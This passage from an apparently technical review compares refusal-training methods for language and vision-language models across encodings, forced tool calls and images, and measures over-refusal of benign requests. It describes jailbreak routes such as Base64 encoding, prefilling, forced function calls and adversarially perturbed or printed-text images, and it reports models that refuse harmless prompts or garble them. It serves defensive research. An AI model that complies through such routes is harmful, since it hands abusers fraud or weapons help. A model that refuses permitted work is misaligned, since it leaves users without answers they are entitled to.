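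Qwen also had this profile before the training that supposedly produced it, so the starting model may already have had some refusal training. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as both a base model and a reasoning model with a thinking mode, and it refused 17 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 6 percent for the starting Llama and 0.4 percent for Gemma. Earlier refusal training that covered plain English but not codes would produce this profile, which is the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described in 2023.

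### Hidden-state evidence on encoded text

None of the models in that study was trained with a loss on hidden states. Orgad and colleagues provide indirect evidence from pruning experiments, which removed a tiny share of weights that support harmful answers. They gave models 150 harmful requests in Base64, another text encoding. Before pruning, 20.9 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's answers and 17.8 percent of Qwen2.5-32B's exceeded a low threshold for harmfulness. Pruning reduced these shares to 2.0 and 3.1 percent. Harmful answers to encoded requests thus seem to depend on much the same weights as other harmful answers, as a hidden-state defence would require. However, the experiments removed weights rather than training them, so they don't show that RR would affect those weights.

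In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not decode Base64, and none of the models could decode ROT13. A low ASR here reflects inability rather than refusal, as it probably did for Zulu. The models' failure to decode ROT13 also casts some doubt on the 20 to 30 percent ASR that Nguyen and colleagues report for Llama on that cipher. LlamaGuard-3 checks whether an answer is harmful, so it could count harmful text that has little to do with the encoded request.

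Chua and colleagues' test on CodeAttack prompts comes closest to a matched comparison. Adding hidden-state terms to text training reduced the vulnerability, but most of it remained.

### Circuit breakers and function calls

In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested RR on tool use with a set of 100 harmful requests, including the lottery email. The requests cover cybercrime, disinformation, fraud and harassment, and each comes with the definition of a function the model can call. For the lottery email, the function takes a recipient, a subject, a body and attachments. The model decides whether to call the function in the direct setting, but in the forced setting its answer has to begin with the function's name, which is a form of prefilling.

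| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | Safety instruction in the prompt | With RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, direct request (%) | 58 | 29 | 8 |
| Compliance, forced function call (%) | 82 | 78 | 14 |
| Score on harmless function calls | 74.8 | 72.0 | 76.0 |

RR reduced compliance by 86 percent on direct requests and by 83 percent under forced calls. The safety instruction halved compliance with direct requests but had almost no effect under forced calls. The last row, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, shows that RR did not reduce compliance by making the model unable to use tools.

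The training data included function calls, so this is not a held-out test of tool use. Zou and colleagues took function definitions from a public dataset, had a language model write harmful requests for them, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to carry out the requests. The harmful calls went into the circuit-breaker set. The dataset's ordinary function calls went into the retain set, which helps to explain why the model stayed good at harmless calls. They removed training examples whose wording overlapped with the test, using a stricter limit than they had for HarmBench, so the test requests themselves were new.

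The original model's results are better evidence about transfer. Llama-3 complied with 12 percent of plain HarmBench requests in prose and 58 percent of direct tool requests. The requests and judges differ, but a gap this wide suggests that Meta's refusal training carried over poorly to tool use. RR's protection was also weaker with tools, despite the extra training data. The RR model complied with 8 percent of direct tool requests, compared with 1 percent of plain requests in prose. Its compliance rate was 14 percent under forced function calls, compared with 3 percent under prefilling.

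The experiment would have been much more useful with two more models. An RR model trained without the function calls would have shown how well refusal transfers from prose to tool use. A model trained with SFT or DPO on the same function-calling requests would have shown whether the loss mattered, since a prompt instruction is a weak baseline for any kind of fine-tuning.

Refusal may transfer unevenly to tool calls. The call that sends the lottery email contains the whole email, so its hidden states may resemble those of the same fraud in prose. A call that deletes a file may contain only a command and a file name, and whether it does harm depends on whose file it is. Zou and colleagues say they designed RR to stop content that a model should never produce, but many harmful actions consist of calls that would be acceptable in another context.

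### Agent benchmarks without tool data in training

Some newer models also refuse a harmful request in text while still attempting the forbidden tool call. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found this behavior when it tested six frontier models in six regulated fields, including 219 cases under system prompts that stressed safety. The wording of the system prompt changed tool-call safety by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. The study compares finished models, not training methods, so it doesn't show whether training refusal on text causes the gap between what models say and what they do.

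No one seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that runs a model on an agent benchmark when its refusal was trained on hidden states and its safety training contained no tool data. RepBend would suit such a test because Yousefpour and colleagues drew its training data from three collections of chat prompts and instructions. Until someone runs one, the claim that hidden-state training transfers further to tool use has no direct support.

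*AgentHarm* (2024) is an obvious benchmark for tool use. According to *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), its public test set has 176 harmful requests, and scoring depends on which tools the agent calls, with what arguments, in what order and to what effect. That study counts completed steps even when the agent later refuses, because an agent may carry out part of a harmful task first. This would matter for RR, which often interrupts an answer after it has begun. An agent that breaks down after sending 50 of 100 scam emails has already done harm, whereas a half-written scam in a chat window is of little use to anyone.

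A test of tool use should also run every model in the same framework, the software that connects a model to its tools. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of 2,653 cases for computer-use agents, found that safety varied substantially with the framework. The test should score forced tool calls separately because, according to *AgentHarm*, forcing a call may by itself reduce refusals.

Hidden states carry useful signals during tool use. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) used them to detect agents that had begun to follow instructions planted by an attacker. Detection worked better with the hidden state at the tool's input than with the one at the function call. But the detector's training and test examples came from the same collection of agent runs, so the result doesn't show whether a signal learned from chat would still work with tools.

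## Testing transfer from text to images

The lottery request can also be sent as a picture, for example a picture of the printed request with the message "Do what this says". A model that refuses the typed version will refuse the picture only if it produces similar hidden states, or if the model detects the fraud once it starts writing the email.

### How an image reaches the language model

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, describe the usual design of a vision-language model in three steps:

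$$e_I = V(x_I), \qquad e_{IT} = P(e_I), \qquad y = L(e_T, e_{IT})$$

An image encoder V turns the image x_I into feature vectors, and a projection layer P converts these into the kind of vectors the language model L uses for tokens. The language model processes them together with the text vectors e_T and generates the answer y. The image therefore takes up extra positions in the language model's input, and the same weights process words and images. Refusal training on text changes those weights, so it could also affect how the model responds to images.

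Two results make this more plausible. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes images built to match a model's hidden states for a word such as "Jupiter". For many concepts, the images were recognizable even when they matched only the first layer. This shows that some images can produce hidden states similar to a word's, though an ordinary photograph of Jupiter might not. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model could still answer questions about an image after random noise had replaced it, as long as the hidden states at the text tokens came from the run with the original image. Visual information evidently reaches the text positions, where training on text has its effect.

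However, the projected image vectors don't have to resemble the vectors of any real token. Developers also train the projection mostly on harmless captions and questions, so that training doesn't specifically connect a picture of a weapon to refusal.

### Three tests and three places for harm

Researchers have tested safety on images in three ways. Some train a vision-language model to refuse harmful requests using only text data, then test it on images. Others train the model on both text and images, or add vision to a language model that already refuses harmful text. Only the first and third methods measure transfer from text to images, because the second trains the model on harmful image prompts.

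The result also depends on where the harm is.

| Source of the harm | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Write an email saying she won the lottery and must reply to claim it" | A lottery ticket |
| Image | "Do what this says" | The same request in printed letters |
| Combination | "Can my dog eat the whole bar?" | Dark chocolate |

A model can refuse the first request without looking at the image. To judge the third, it needs both the text and the image, and the right response is more a warning than a refusal.

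### Circuit breakers trained on text and images

Zou and colleagues applied RR to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B in 2024. They froze the image encoder and projection layer, trained adapters in layers 14 to 16 of the language model, and computed the loss at layer 16. Training alternated between text examples and image-text examples. To make the harmful image-text examples, they had one model describe ordinary photographs and an uncensored model write related harmful requests and answers. The loss covered all tokens after the image.

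The test used 133 harmful image-text pairs, 54 from HarmBench and 79 from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of image-based requests. In the perturbed setting, an attacker with full access to the model altered the pixels of each image to make the model comply. The researchers judged the answers by hand. The paper gives only percentages, so the numbers of pairs shown here are calculated from them.

| ASR (%), no attack / perturbed image | Pairs | Original | Safety instruction | RR |
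|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 35 | 77.1 / 88.6 | 14.3 / 91.4 | 8.6 / 22.9 |
| Hate speech and bias | 22 | 45.5 / 86.4 | 0.0 / 90.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Malware | 5 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Physical harm | 22 | 81.8 / 86.4 | 22.7 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 18.2 |
| Economic harm | 7 | 57.1 / 100.0 | 14.3 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 14.3 |
| Fraud | 27 | 92.6 / 96.3 | 11.1 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 18.5 |
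| Privacy violation | 15 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 13.3 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 6.7 |
| All | 133 | 77.4 / 91.0 | 12.0 / 96.2 | 2.3 / 14.3 |

RR reduced the attack success rate by 97 percent without an attack and by 84 percent with perturbed images. A safety instruction in the prompt worked well without an attack but was useless against perturbed images, much as it was with forced tool calls. RR barely changed the model's scores on two tests of visual ability (from 34.7 to 34.2 on MMMU, and from 79.2 to 79.3 on LLaVA-Wild).

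This is good evidence that RR works in a vision-language model, even against perturbations that were absent from training. But half of the training steps used images, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer from text. As with function calls, it also has no SFT or DPO run on the same examples for comparison.

Some of the test pairs also state the harm in the text. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran a safety classifier on HarmBench's image behaviours, first with the image and then on the text alone. It flagged 30.9 percent of the pairs as unsafe, and nearly all of those (30.0 percent of the set) were also flagged on the text alone. The classifier missed more than two-thirds of the set, so this result provides little evidence about the remaining pairs. In MM-SafetyBench, the text often refers only to "this product", and the harm appears only in the image. Zou and colleagues don't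 report results for the two sources separately.

### Text-only unlearning against image attacks

Chakraborty and colleagues did test transfer. They trained the language-model part of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on text alone, using harmful requests from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and ordinary questions from TruthfulQA. Their loss was

$$L = -0.5\,\ell(\text{harmful answer}) + \ell(\text{refusal}) + KL$$

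where ℓ is the negative log-probability of an answer and the KL term applies to the ordinary questions. All three terms act on output text, so this is token-supervised refusal. For comparison, they trained other versions on image-text attacks from FigStep, which puts requests into images as printed text, or from the more varied JailBreakV.

| ASR (%), LLaVA-1.5 / LLaVA-1.6 | Text requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV |
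|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.2 / 12.2 | 75.7 / 54.9 | 37.5 / 40.7 |
| Text-only unlearning | 6.0 / 5.9 | 7.5 / 2.1 | 1.8 / 1.6 |
| Image-text unlearning, FigStep | 11.1 / 10.1 | 28.5 / 26.8 | 21.0 / 20.0 |
| Image-text SFT, FigStep | 15.1 / 11.5 | 61.1 / 53.3 | 38.2 / 39.2 |
| Image-text SFT, JailBreakV | 9.8 / 7.6 | 7.9 / 4.9 | 6.8 / 5.3 |

Text-only unlearning had the lowest rates on both image attacks, shown in the last two columns. The classifier used for these figures sometimes flagged harmless answers, which probably inflates the low rates on text. A second measure, based on finding refusal phrases in the answers, is better for calculating a transfer ratio. On LLaVA-1.5, it gives relative reductions of 93 percent on text requests and 91 percent on Jailbreak in Pieces, so the ratio is about 0.98.

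Jailbreak in Pieces is the harder of the two tests because the harm is largely in the image. One prompt is a request to identify the objects in a picture of drug equipment and explain how to make them. Refusal learned from text therefore transferred to harm shown in an image, at least in this test.

Chakraborty and colleagues explain this result in much the same way that Zou's group explains RR. SFT teaches a model what to do with particular prompts, while their loss penalizes the harmful answer whatever the input. If that is correct, the advantage comes from training on harmful answers and doesn't require a loss on hidden states. They had no text-only SFT version for comparison, and FigStep is a small, uniform dataset, which may be why image-text training on it did poorly. They accept that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether the data include images.

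The model may also have become less useful than their tests showed. Accuracy on a visual question-answering test stayed at about 68 percent for LLaVA-1.5, but those questions are very different from requests for instructions. When Hu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with text-only unlearning, it produced repetitive text and scored zero on two tests of general visual ability. They found no such failure with text-only SFT or DPO. The unlearning loss has no lower limit, the weakness that NPO was designed to avoid, so damage to the model may explain part of the low ASR.

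### When the text does not give the harm away

Hu and colleagues built VLSBench to test how models respond to harmful requests whose text looks harmless. GPT-4o rewrote harmful questions to remove anything suspicious, and an image supplied the missing context. In one of the 2,241 pairs, a picture of drugs and syringes accompanies a question about getting fast results with the equipment. The benchmark includes both images that show harm themselves and pairs that are harmful only when the image and text are combined. GPT-4o also grades the responses, and it counts both refusals and adequate warnings as safe.

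The table compares it with SafeBench, where the text usually repeats the harmful content of the image. The rates are 100 minus the published safety rates.

| Unsafe answers (%), SafeBench / VLSBench | Original | Text-only SFT | Image-text SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.4 / 93.4 | 3.6 / 86.0 | 0.8 / 78.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35.4 / 91.4 | 2.2 / 85.3 | 1.0 / 72.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.8 / 86.2 | 1.2 / 32.6 | 0.0 / 21.6 |

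Text-only SFT left almost no unsafe answers on SafeBench, but on VLSBench it removed only 7 to 8 percent of the LLaVA models' unsafe answers. Text-only DPO gave the same result as SFT on the 7B model, and a text-only unlearning method did slightly worse. Hu and colleagues conclude that text training is enough when the text reveals the harm and that image-text training is preferable otherwise.

Their Qwen2-VL result is more favourable to text-only training than that conclusion suggests. Text-only SFT removed 62 percent of the model's unsafe answers on VLSBench, which is 83 percent of the reduction achieved by image-text SFT. But most of the safe answers were warnings, and without matching harmless pairs it's hard to know whether the model got better at noticing harm or started warning about everything. Qwen2-VL may have differed from LLaVA because it understands images better and can therefore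 recognize more of the harmful content it should refuse.

VLSBench is also hard for reasons unrelated to images. On a sample of 200 pairs, Hu and colleagues replaced each image with a caption and gave the text to text-only language models. Llama-3.1-8B answered safely 33.5 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 22 percent, compared with 16 percent for Qwen2-VL-7B with the real images. Some captions may have left out the dangerous detail, but these models evidently miss a lot of implied harm even in plain text. A failure on VLSBench is therefore weak evidence that refusal did not transfer from text to images.

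### Adding vision to a model that already refuses

In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) compared how models respond to the same harmful content as images and as text. They collected 20,531 images of weapons, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and had a model caption each one. They then asked three vision-language models to describe the harmful content of either the image or the caption, and also gave the captions to the language models that these were built on. The table shows how often the models avoided a harmful answer, averaged over seven kinds of image.

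| Harmful answers avoided (%) | Language model, caption | Vision-language model, caption | Vision-language model, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 33.8 | 33.0 | 0.9 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 23.5 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 75.9 | 74.6 | 4.6 |

Adding vision barely reduced refusal on text, but hardly any of that refusal carried over to images. The task is an odd test of refusal, because describing a photograph of a cigarette harms nobody and a good model might reasonably do it. But the same objection applies to the captions, so it doesn't explain the gap between text and images.

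Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch in the layers where refusal forms, where an image's hidden states differ too much from those of the corresponding text. When they added the caption's average hidden state to the image's states in those layers, the models refused more often. This supports their explanation, but the added state also gives the model much of the information in the caption.

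Their remedy, called TGA, trains the image states to resemble the caption's. Let I, C and R be the average hidden states at one layer for the image, its caption and a related text retrieved from a database. The loss adds up over layers:

$$L_{guide} = \sum_{layers}\left[-\cos(I, C) + \log\left(1 + e^{\cos(R, C) - \cos(I, C)}\right)\right]$$

Suppose that, at one layer, the retrieved text has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the caption and the image has one of 0.2. That layer then contributes 0.71 to the loss. If training raises the image's similarity to 0.8, the contribution falls to −0.20. The model also receives ordinary language-model training at the same time, on 1.2 million standard image examples and no safety images.

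TGA's model, built on Mistral-7B, avoided giving harmful answers to images 21.2 percent of the time. That is 63 percent of Mistral's own rate on captions. LLaVA-1.6, also built on Mistral, had a rate on images that was only 3 percent of Mistral's caption rate. A version trained with Chakraborty's unlearning loss avoided harmful answers 13.5 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues call that baseline textual, but its name matches the name of the version trained on FigStep images, so they seem not to have compared TGA with text-only unlearning.

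TGA brings the hidden states of images closer to those of text, so that any refusal Mistral had already learned can apply to images. It doesn't train refusal itself, so the result supports aligning hidden states but leaves open how to train refusal. Retrieval makes the result slightly harder to interpret, because the database included 5,000 harmful texts and the model could receive one of them along with a harmful image. However, TGA was still safer than LLaVA-1.5 without retrieved text at test time.

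### How an image shifts the hidden states

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared image prompts with versions in which a caption replaced the image. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, a linear probe trained on captioned prompts separated safe from unsafe ones with about 90 percent accuracy. A probe trained and tested on image prompts reached only about 65 percent. The probe trained on captioned prompts labelled about 70 percent of unsafe image prompts as safe.

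They then compared two differences of means. The safety direction s goes from the mean for unsafe captioned prompts to the mean for safe ones, and the image shift m goes from the mean for captioned prompts to the mean for the same prompts with images. The cosine between s and m was above 0.7 for harmful prompts that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Even a blank image moved harmful requests towards the safe side.

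This account can't explain the effect of every image. In three of the five models tested, requests with generated pictures had a lower attack success rate than the text versions. For LLaVA-1.5, the rate was 49.2 percent with text alone and 45.4 percent with generated pictures, but 69.3 percent when the image contained printed text. A general push towards the safe side should have raised the rate for both kinds of image.

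Their correction, ShiftDC, removes the part of the shift that lies along s while the model runs:

$$h' = h - \frac{m \cdot s}{s \cdot s}\,s$$

Here m is the shift for the individual prompt. Suppose s is (4, 0), the captioned request has the state (1, 2), and the image version has the state (4, 5). Then m is (3, 3), and its part along s is (3, 0). Subtracting that part from the image version's state gives the corrected state, (1, 5). Its first number now matches the caption's, so ShiftDC's protection depends on a caption that mentions the harm. The second number is unchanged from the image version.

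| ASR (%), LLaVA-1.5-7B | No defence | Captioning (ECSO) | Defensive prompt (AdaShield) | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, generated picture | 45.4 | 40.3 | 42.6 | 38.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, printed text | 69.3 | 43.0 | 42.6 | 39.7 |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 70.5 | 48.8 | 45.8 | 43.6 |
| FigStep | 62.4 | 9.7 | 12.4 | 8.5 |

ShiftDC had the lowest ASR in each row, but its lead over ECSO, which converts the image into text, was small, so much of the benefit may come from the caption. ShiftDC preserved visual ability better, scoring 30.4 on the MM-Vet benchmark compared with 25.4 for ECSO and 30.5 for the undefended model. The comparison includes no model trained with SFT or DPO. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a similar account of image jailbreaks and estimates the shift without a caption.

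### Evidence from newer models

Refusal directions computed from text still work on images in newer models. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports this for several models and uses it in MARS, which strengthens refusal along a text-derived direction without training. On Qwen3-VL, MARS increased refusals of video jailbreaks by 59.4 percent. Images may thus resemble low-resource languages, where harmful prompts often activate a shared direction too weakly. Amplifying activations can also increase refusals of safe inputs. In *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026), this happened when scaling activations made Qwen3-VL-4B reject 96 percent of unsafe inputs.

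Token supervision can also move the hidden states of harmful image prompts. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies grounding, the task of locating something in an image. Before safety training, Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states for harmful questions about images already extended towards the refusal region, while those for matching grounding tasks stayed near compliance. So refusal can fail to carry over from one image task to another, even when both use the same kind of image. Fine-tuning moved the harmful grounding states towards refusal and left harmless controls in place. A variant trained with SFT had the same effect, but smaller.

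Training on images doesn't fully carry over to text either. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model fine-tuned on harmful image data had a misalignment score of 71 on questions with images and 41 on text-only questions.

No published experiment seems to have trained a model with RR or RepBend on text alone and then tested it on images. A useful experiment would train copies of the same vision-language model on text alone, each with a different method (RR, RepBend, SFT or NPO), then present each harmful request as plain text, as a caption, as printed words and as a picture. It would also need to test the plain-text request with an unrelated image attached. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that such an image changes how readily a model refuses, even when the prompt tells the model to ignore it. Without this control, a difference between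 the text and picture results could come from the presence of any image.

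## Measuring refusals of benign requests

A model can pass a held-out test of harmful requests without having learned anything about harm if it refuses everything, or refuses anything unfamiliar, such as every request in Zulu or every picture. Researchers can rule this out only by also sending benign requests of the same kind and counting how many the model answers. A transfer result therefore needs this count as well as a low attack success rate (ASR) on the new kind of input.

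### Three kinds of benign request

Benign test sets differ in how their requests resemble harmful ones.

| Test set | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest (safe part) | Plain questions with alarming words | "How can I kill an hour before the lottery draw?" |
| WildJailbreak (benign part) | Harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak | A long role-play in which a lottery official congratulates a real winner |
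| WildChat | Real conversations with ChatGPT | "Write to my landlord about the broken tap" |

XSTest checks whether single words in a benign request trigger a refusal. *SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of Llama-2-7B refusing a question about how to kill the lights in a room because it mistook the lights for a victim. WildJailbreak's benign prompts check whether elaborate framing triggers a refusal. Ordinary chat logs contain few requests of either kind, so they show how often a typical user would notice needless refusals.

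A model can do well on one set and badly on another. In Yousefpour and colleagues' tests, R2D2, the Mistral model with adversarial training, answered 96.8 percent of the benign WildJailbreak prompts but had the lowest XSTest score of any Mistral version. It also fulfilled 44 percent of the harmful requests in WildGuardTest, some of which use similar framing, so its WildJailbreak result doesn't show that it can tell benign requests from harmful ones. The framing seems to have had no effect on its answers.

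### Refusal rates in real conversations

In 2024, Zou and colleagues measured how often models refused 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat. RR raised the refusal rate from 2.2 to 6.2 percent on Llama-3-8B and from 2.0 to 3.4 percent on Mistral-7B. R2D2 refused 10.6 percent of the requests, and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model, refused 20.6 percent.

The number of requests Llama-3 refused rose from 11 to 31, which is too large a change to be chance. Mistral's refusals rose from 10 to 17, which could be chance. RR clearly caused fewer refusals of benign requests than adversarial training did, but the experiment did not include a model trained with SFT or DPO on the same examples.

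A low refusal rate on chat logs can also hide a serious problem for some users. Suppose one benign request in a hundred resembles a harmful one, and a model refuses half of those and none of the others. Its refusal rate on chat logs is only 0.5 percent, but a crime novelist or security analyst who often makes such requests would be refused too often to rely on it.

### Why garbled answers have to count

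When RR makes a model respond to a harmless request with incoherent text, a search for phrases such as "I can't help" finds no refusal. Zou and colleagues added a perplexity check for this reason. The check is sensible, but it can miss repetitive text, which has low perplexity because it is easy to predict.

Wertheizer and colleagues show that refusal phrases alone can be misleading. They tested several methods on 1,320 harmless but sensitive prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark and introduced a benign garble rate, the percentage of answers to benign prompts that are gibberish.

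| Change from the original model | Garbled answers (%) | Refusals (points) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, Llama-3 | 77.1 | −48.6 | −0.18 |
| RepBend, Llama-3 | 0.1 | +9.2 | −0.19 |
| AnchorRep, Llama-3 | 0 | −7.7 | +0.11 |
| RR, Mistral | 22.1 | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| RepBend, Mistral | 10.0 | +9.9 | −0.07 |
| AnchorRep, Mistral | 0 | +4.1 | −0.05 |

The garble column gives a rate, and the other columns give changes. RR lowered Llama-3's refusal rate on OR-Bench by 48.6 points, but this doesn't show that the model became more helpful. It stopped refusing because it had stopped making sense, and at most 23 percent of its answers could have been coherent. The original Llama-3 must have refused at least 48.6 percent of these prompts, so OR-Bench is evidently a much harsher test than WildChat.

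The MT-Bench score hardly changed, so the breakdown must have been concentrated on sensitive subjects, where a general ability test would not reveal it.

Wertheizer and colleagues found that their defended models sometimes answered harmful requests fluently but with invented or useless content, which they call hollow compliance. If a model did the same with a harmless question about medicine, neither a search for refusals nor a garble detector would detect this, so someone would have to check whether the answer was accurate and useful.

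### What the XSTest score counts

Yousefpour and colleagues report the most complete set of scores, but their XSTest column is easy to misread because it seems to cover both safe and unsafe requests. They describe it as a compliance rate over 450 requests, judged by GPT-4, and XSTest contains 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones. Nearly all the published percentages also correspond to a whole number of requests out of 450.

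Taken literally, the original Llama-3's score of 85.11 percent would mean that it answered 383 requests, at least 133 of them unsafe. That is hard to believe of a model that fulfilled only 22 percent of plain HarmBench requests. Cao and colleagues report a combined score that fits much better:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{safe requests answered} + \text{unsafe requests refused}}{450}$$

If Yousefpour and colleagues used the same formula, a model that refuses everything would score 44 percent and one that answers everything would score 56 percent. DPO scored 63.11 percent on Llama-3, which would be 284 correct decisions out of 450. If that model refused all 200 unsafe requests, it answered only 84 of the 250 safe ones, or 34 percent. That rate is close to its result on the benign WildJailbreak prompts, which supports reading the score as a combined one.

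The XSTest score therefore rewards safety as well as helpfulness, so a model that becomes more cautious can offset its losses on safe prompts with gains on unsafe ones. The benign WildJailbreak column avoids this problem. Yousefpour and colleagues state that it covers 210 prompts, but every percentage is a multiple of 0.4, which implies 250.

### The trade-off on Llama-3

The next table compares harmful requests fulfilled with benign requests answered. The gap is the second number minus the first. It is zero if a model refuses everything or answers everything.

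| Llama-3-8B | WildGuardTest ASR (%) | Benign WildJailbreak answered (%) | Gap | XSTest score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.49 | 92.0 | 76.5 | 85.11 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 2.27 | 65.6 | 63.3 | 74.45 |
| SFT | 10.15 | 90.8 | 80.7 | 80.44 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 28.4 | 27.7 | 63.11 |
| NPO | 0.95 | 43.2 | 42.3 | 74.45 |
| RMU | 11.75 | 72.4 | 60.7 | 76.89 |
| RR, retrained | 7.88 | 89.2 | 81.3 | 84.44 |
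| RR, public model | 3.74 | 52.4 | 48.7 | 85.78 |
| RepBend | 7.34 | 89.2 | 81.9 | 84.11 |

Only SFT, the retrained RR and RepBend separated harmful from benign requests better than the original model did. DPO and NPO had the lowest attack success rates, but they achieved them by refusing most of the benign prompts. NPO's lead over the hidden-state methods on ready-made jailbreaks is therefore much less impressive.

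The gap gives equal weight to a point in either column, but a developer may value them differently. Compared with RepBend, DPO gave 50 fewer harmful answers out of 749 and answered 152 fewer benign prompts out of 250. It therefore lost about nine percentage points of benign answers for each point it cut from ASR. That tradeoff might be acceptable for a model with dangerous knowledge of biology, but hardly for a general assistant.

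Comparing SFT, the retrained RR and RepBend comes closest to holding the rate of benign refusals equal. SFT answered 227 of the benign prompts, and the other two answered 223 each. RepBend fulfilled 55 harmful requests, the retrained RR 59 and SFT 76. The hidden-state methods therefore did better on harmful requests, but only by two or three percentage points on a test that resembles the training data. Chance could almost explain a gap of that size.

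The damage from SFT is clearer in the quality of its answers, which refusal counts also don't measure. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.84 to 6.88, while the retrained RR and RepBend stayed at about 7.7.

These three methods have similar results on Mistral. SFT and the retrained RR both have a gap of 81.3, and RepBend has a gap of 84.7. NPO again had a very low ASR and refused many benign prompts, answering 70 percent. DPO had a high ASR and answered 99.6 percent of benign prompts.

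DPO's training data probably explain part of its poor result on Llama-3. Yousefpour and colleagues built the preference pairs only from harmful requests and always preferred the refusal, so DPO never trained the model to answer benign requests. The SFT data included harmless conversations as well as refusals. The DPO result is therefore weak evidence against preference training itself.

Each method also gives only one point on this trade-off. DPO with fewer steps or a higher β might have landed near SFT, and RepBend with more steps might have landed near NPO. A better experiment would train models with each method at several strengths and compare the resulting curves.

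### Public and retrained checkpoints

The two RR models use the same loss on the same starting model, but the retrained one answered 223 of the 250 benign prompts (89.2 percent) and the public one answered 131 (52.4 percent). On Mistral, the retrained model answered 97.6 percent and the public one 82.0 percent. The difference between the two RR models is larger than the difference between SFT and either of the better hidden-state methods, so the training recipe matters at least as much as the kind of loss.

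The recipes differed in data, learning rate, loss weights and number of steps. The data seem the most likely cause. Yousefpour and colleagues included both harmful and harmless requests in their jailbreak-style training data. Zou and colleagues used no attacks in training, so their model had probably never seen a harmless request that looked like an attack.

The public Llama model resisted attackers with access to its internals better than the retrained version did, but some of that advantage may come from a general tendency to break down, on benign prompts as well as harmful ones. The scores don't separate polite refusals from garbled text among the 119 unanswered benign prompts.

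The XSTest results suggest the opposite, with the public model scoring slightly higher than the original Llama-3. But Zou and colleagues had put XSTest in RR's retain set, so training explicitly preserved the model's hidden states on that dataset. The high score therefore isn't evidence that the public model handles new borderline requests well. It also doesn't prove that the model learned the individual questions, because the retrained version scored almost as well and its listed training data don't include XSTest. AnchorRep's retain set also includes XSTest, so Wertheizer and colleagues treat the test as a secondary measure.

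Results from other groups vary even more. Chua and colleagues' version of RepBend refused most harmless XSTest requests, and Wertheizer and colleagues' version of RR garbled most of its answers on Llama-3. A single over-refusal rate for "circuit breakers" or "RepBend" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which checkpoint and recipe produced it.

Model size may also matter. Yousefpour and colleagues applied RepBend to two more models, keeping its layers and loss weights fixed. The share of benign WildJailbreak prompts answered fell from 98.8 to 82.8 percent on Gemma-2-2B but only from 100 to 99.6 percent on Qwen2.5-14B. Two models are too few to establish a trend, especially when they come from different developers.

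### How refusal spills over

Benign and harmful requests about the same subject share features, so training on one can change how the model responds to the other. Suppose the first number in a hidden state stands for the subject of scams and the second for an intention to deceive. The request for the lottery email has the state (4, 3), a question about how lottery scams work has (4, 0), and a request for a soup recipe has (0, 0).

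The smallest LoRA adapter changes a state in proportion to its product with a vector a. The table shows that product for three adapters.

| Vector a | Lottery email | Question about scams | Soup recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

The first adapter responds to the fraudster and the worried pensioner in the same way. A loss that only rewards change on harmful text would favour the second, because it is the strongest against the fraudulent request, but a developer wants the third.

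All three adapters leave the soup recipe unchanged, so ordinary conversations in the retain set don't distinguish between them. The question about scams does, because the retain loss penalizes the first two adapters for changing it. Borderline examples are therefore more useful for this purpose than a large number of ordinary chats. Training the same adapter with a token loss instead of a hidden-state loss leaves the same ambiguity, which fits Xue and colleagues' finding that SFT linked refusal to harmless details of harmful requests.

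Wertheizer and colleagues measured something like this spillover on Mistral. They compared how the defended model and the frozen anchor arranged each kind of prompt, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. Adding their repulsion term lowered the similarity from 0.58 to 0.28 for harmful prompts, which were the term's target, and from 0.75 to 0.66 for borderline ones. The drop for borderline prompts was about 30 percent as large as the drop for harmful ones. Similarity for benign prompts stayed at about 0.96, but doubling the term's weight lowered it to 0.14 and raised over-refusal by 49 points.

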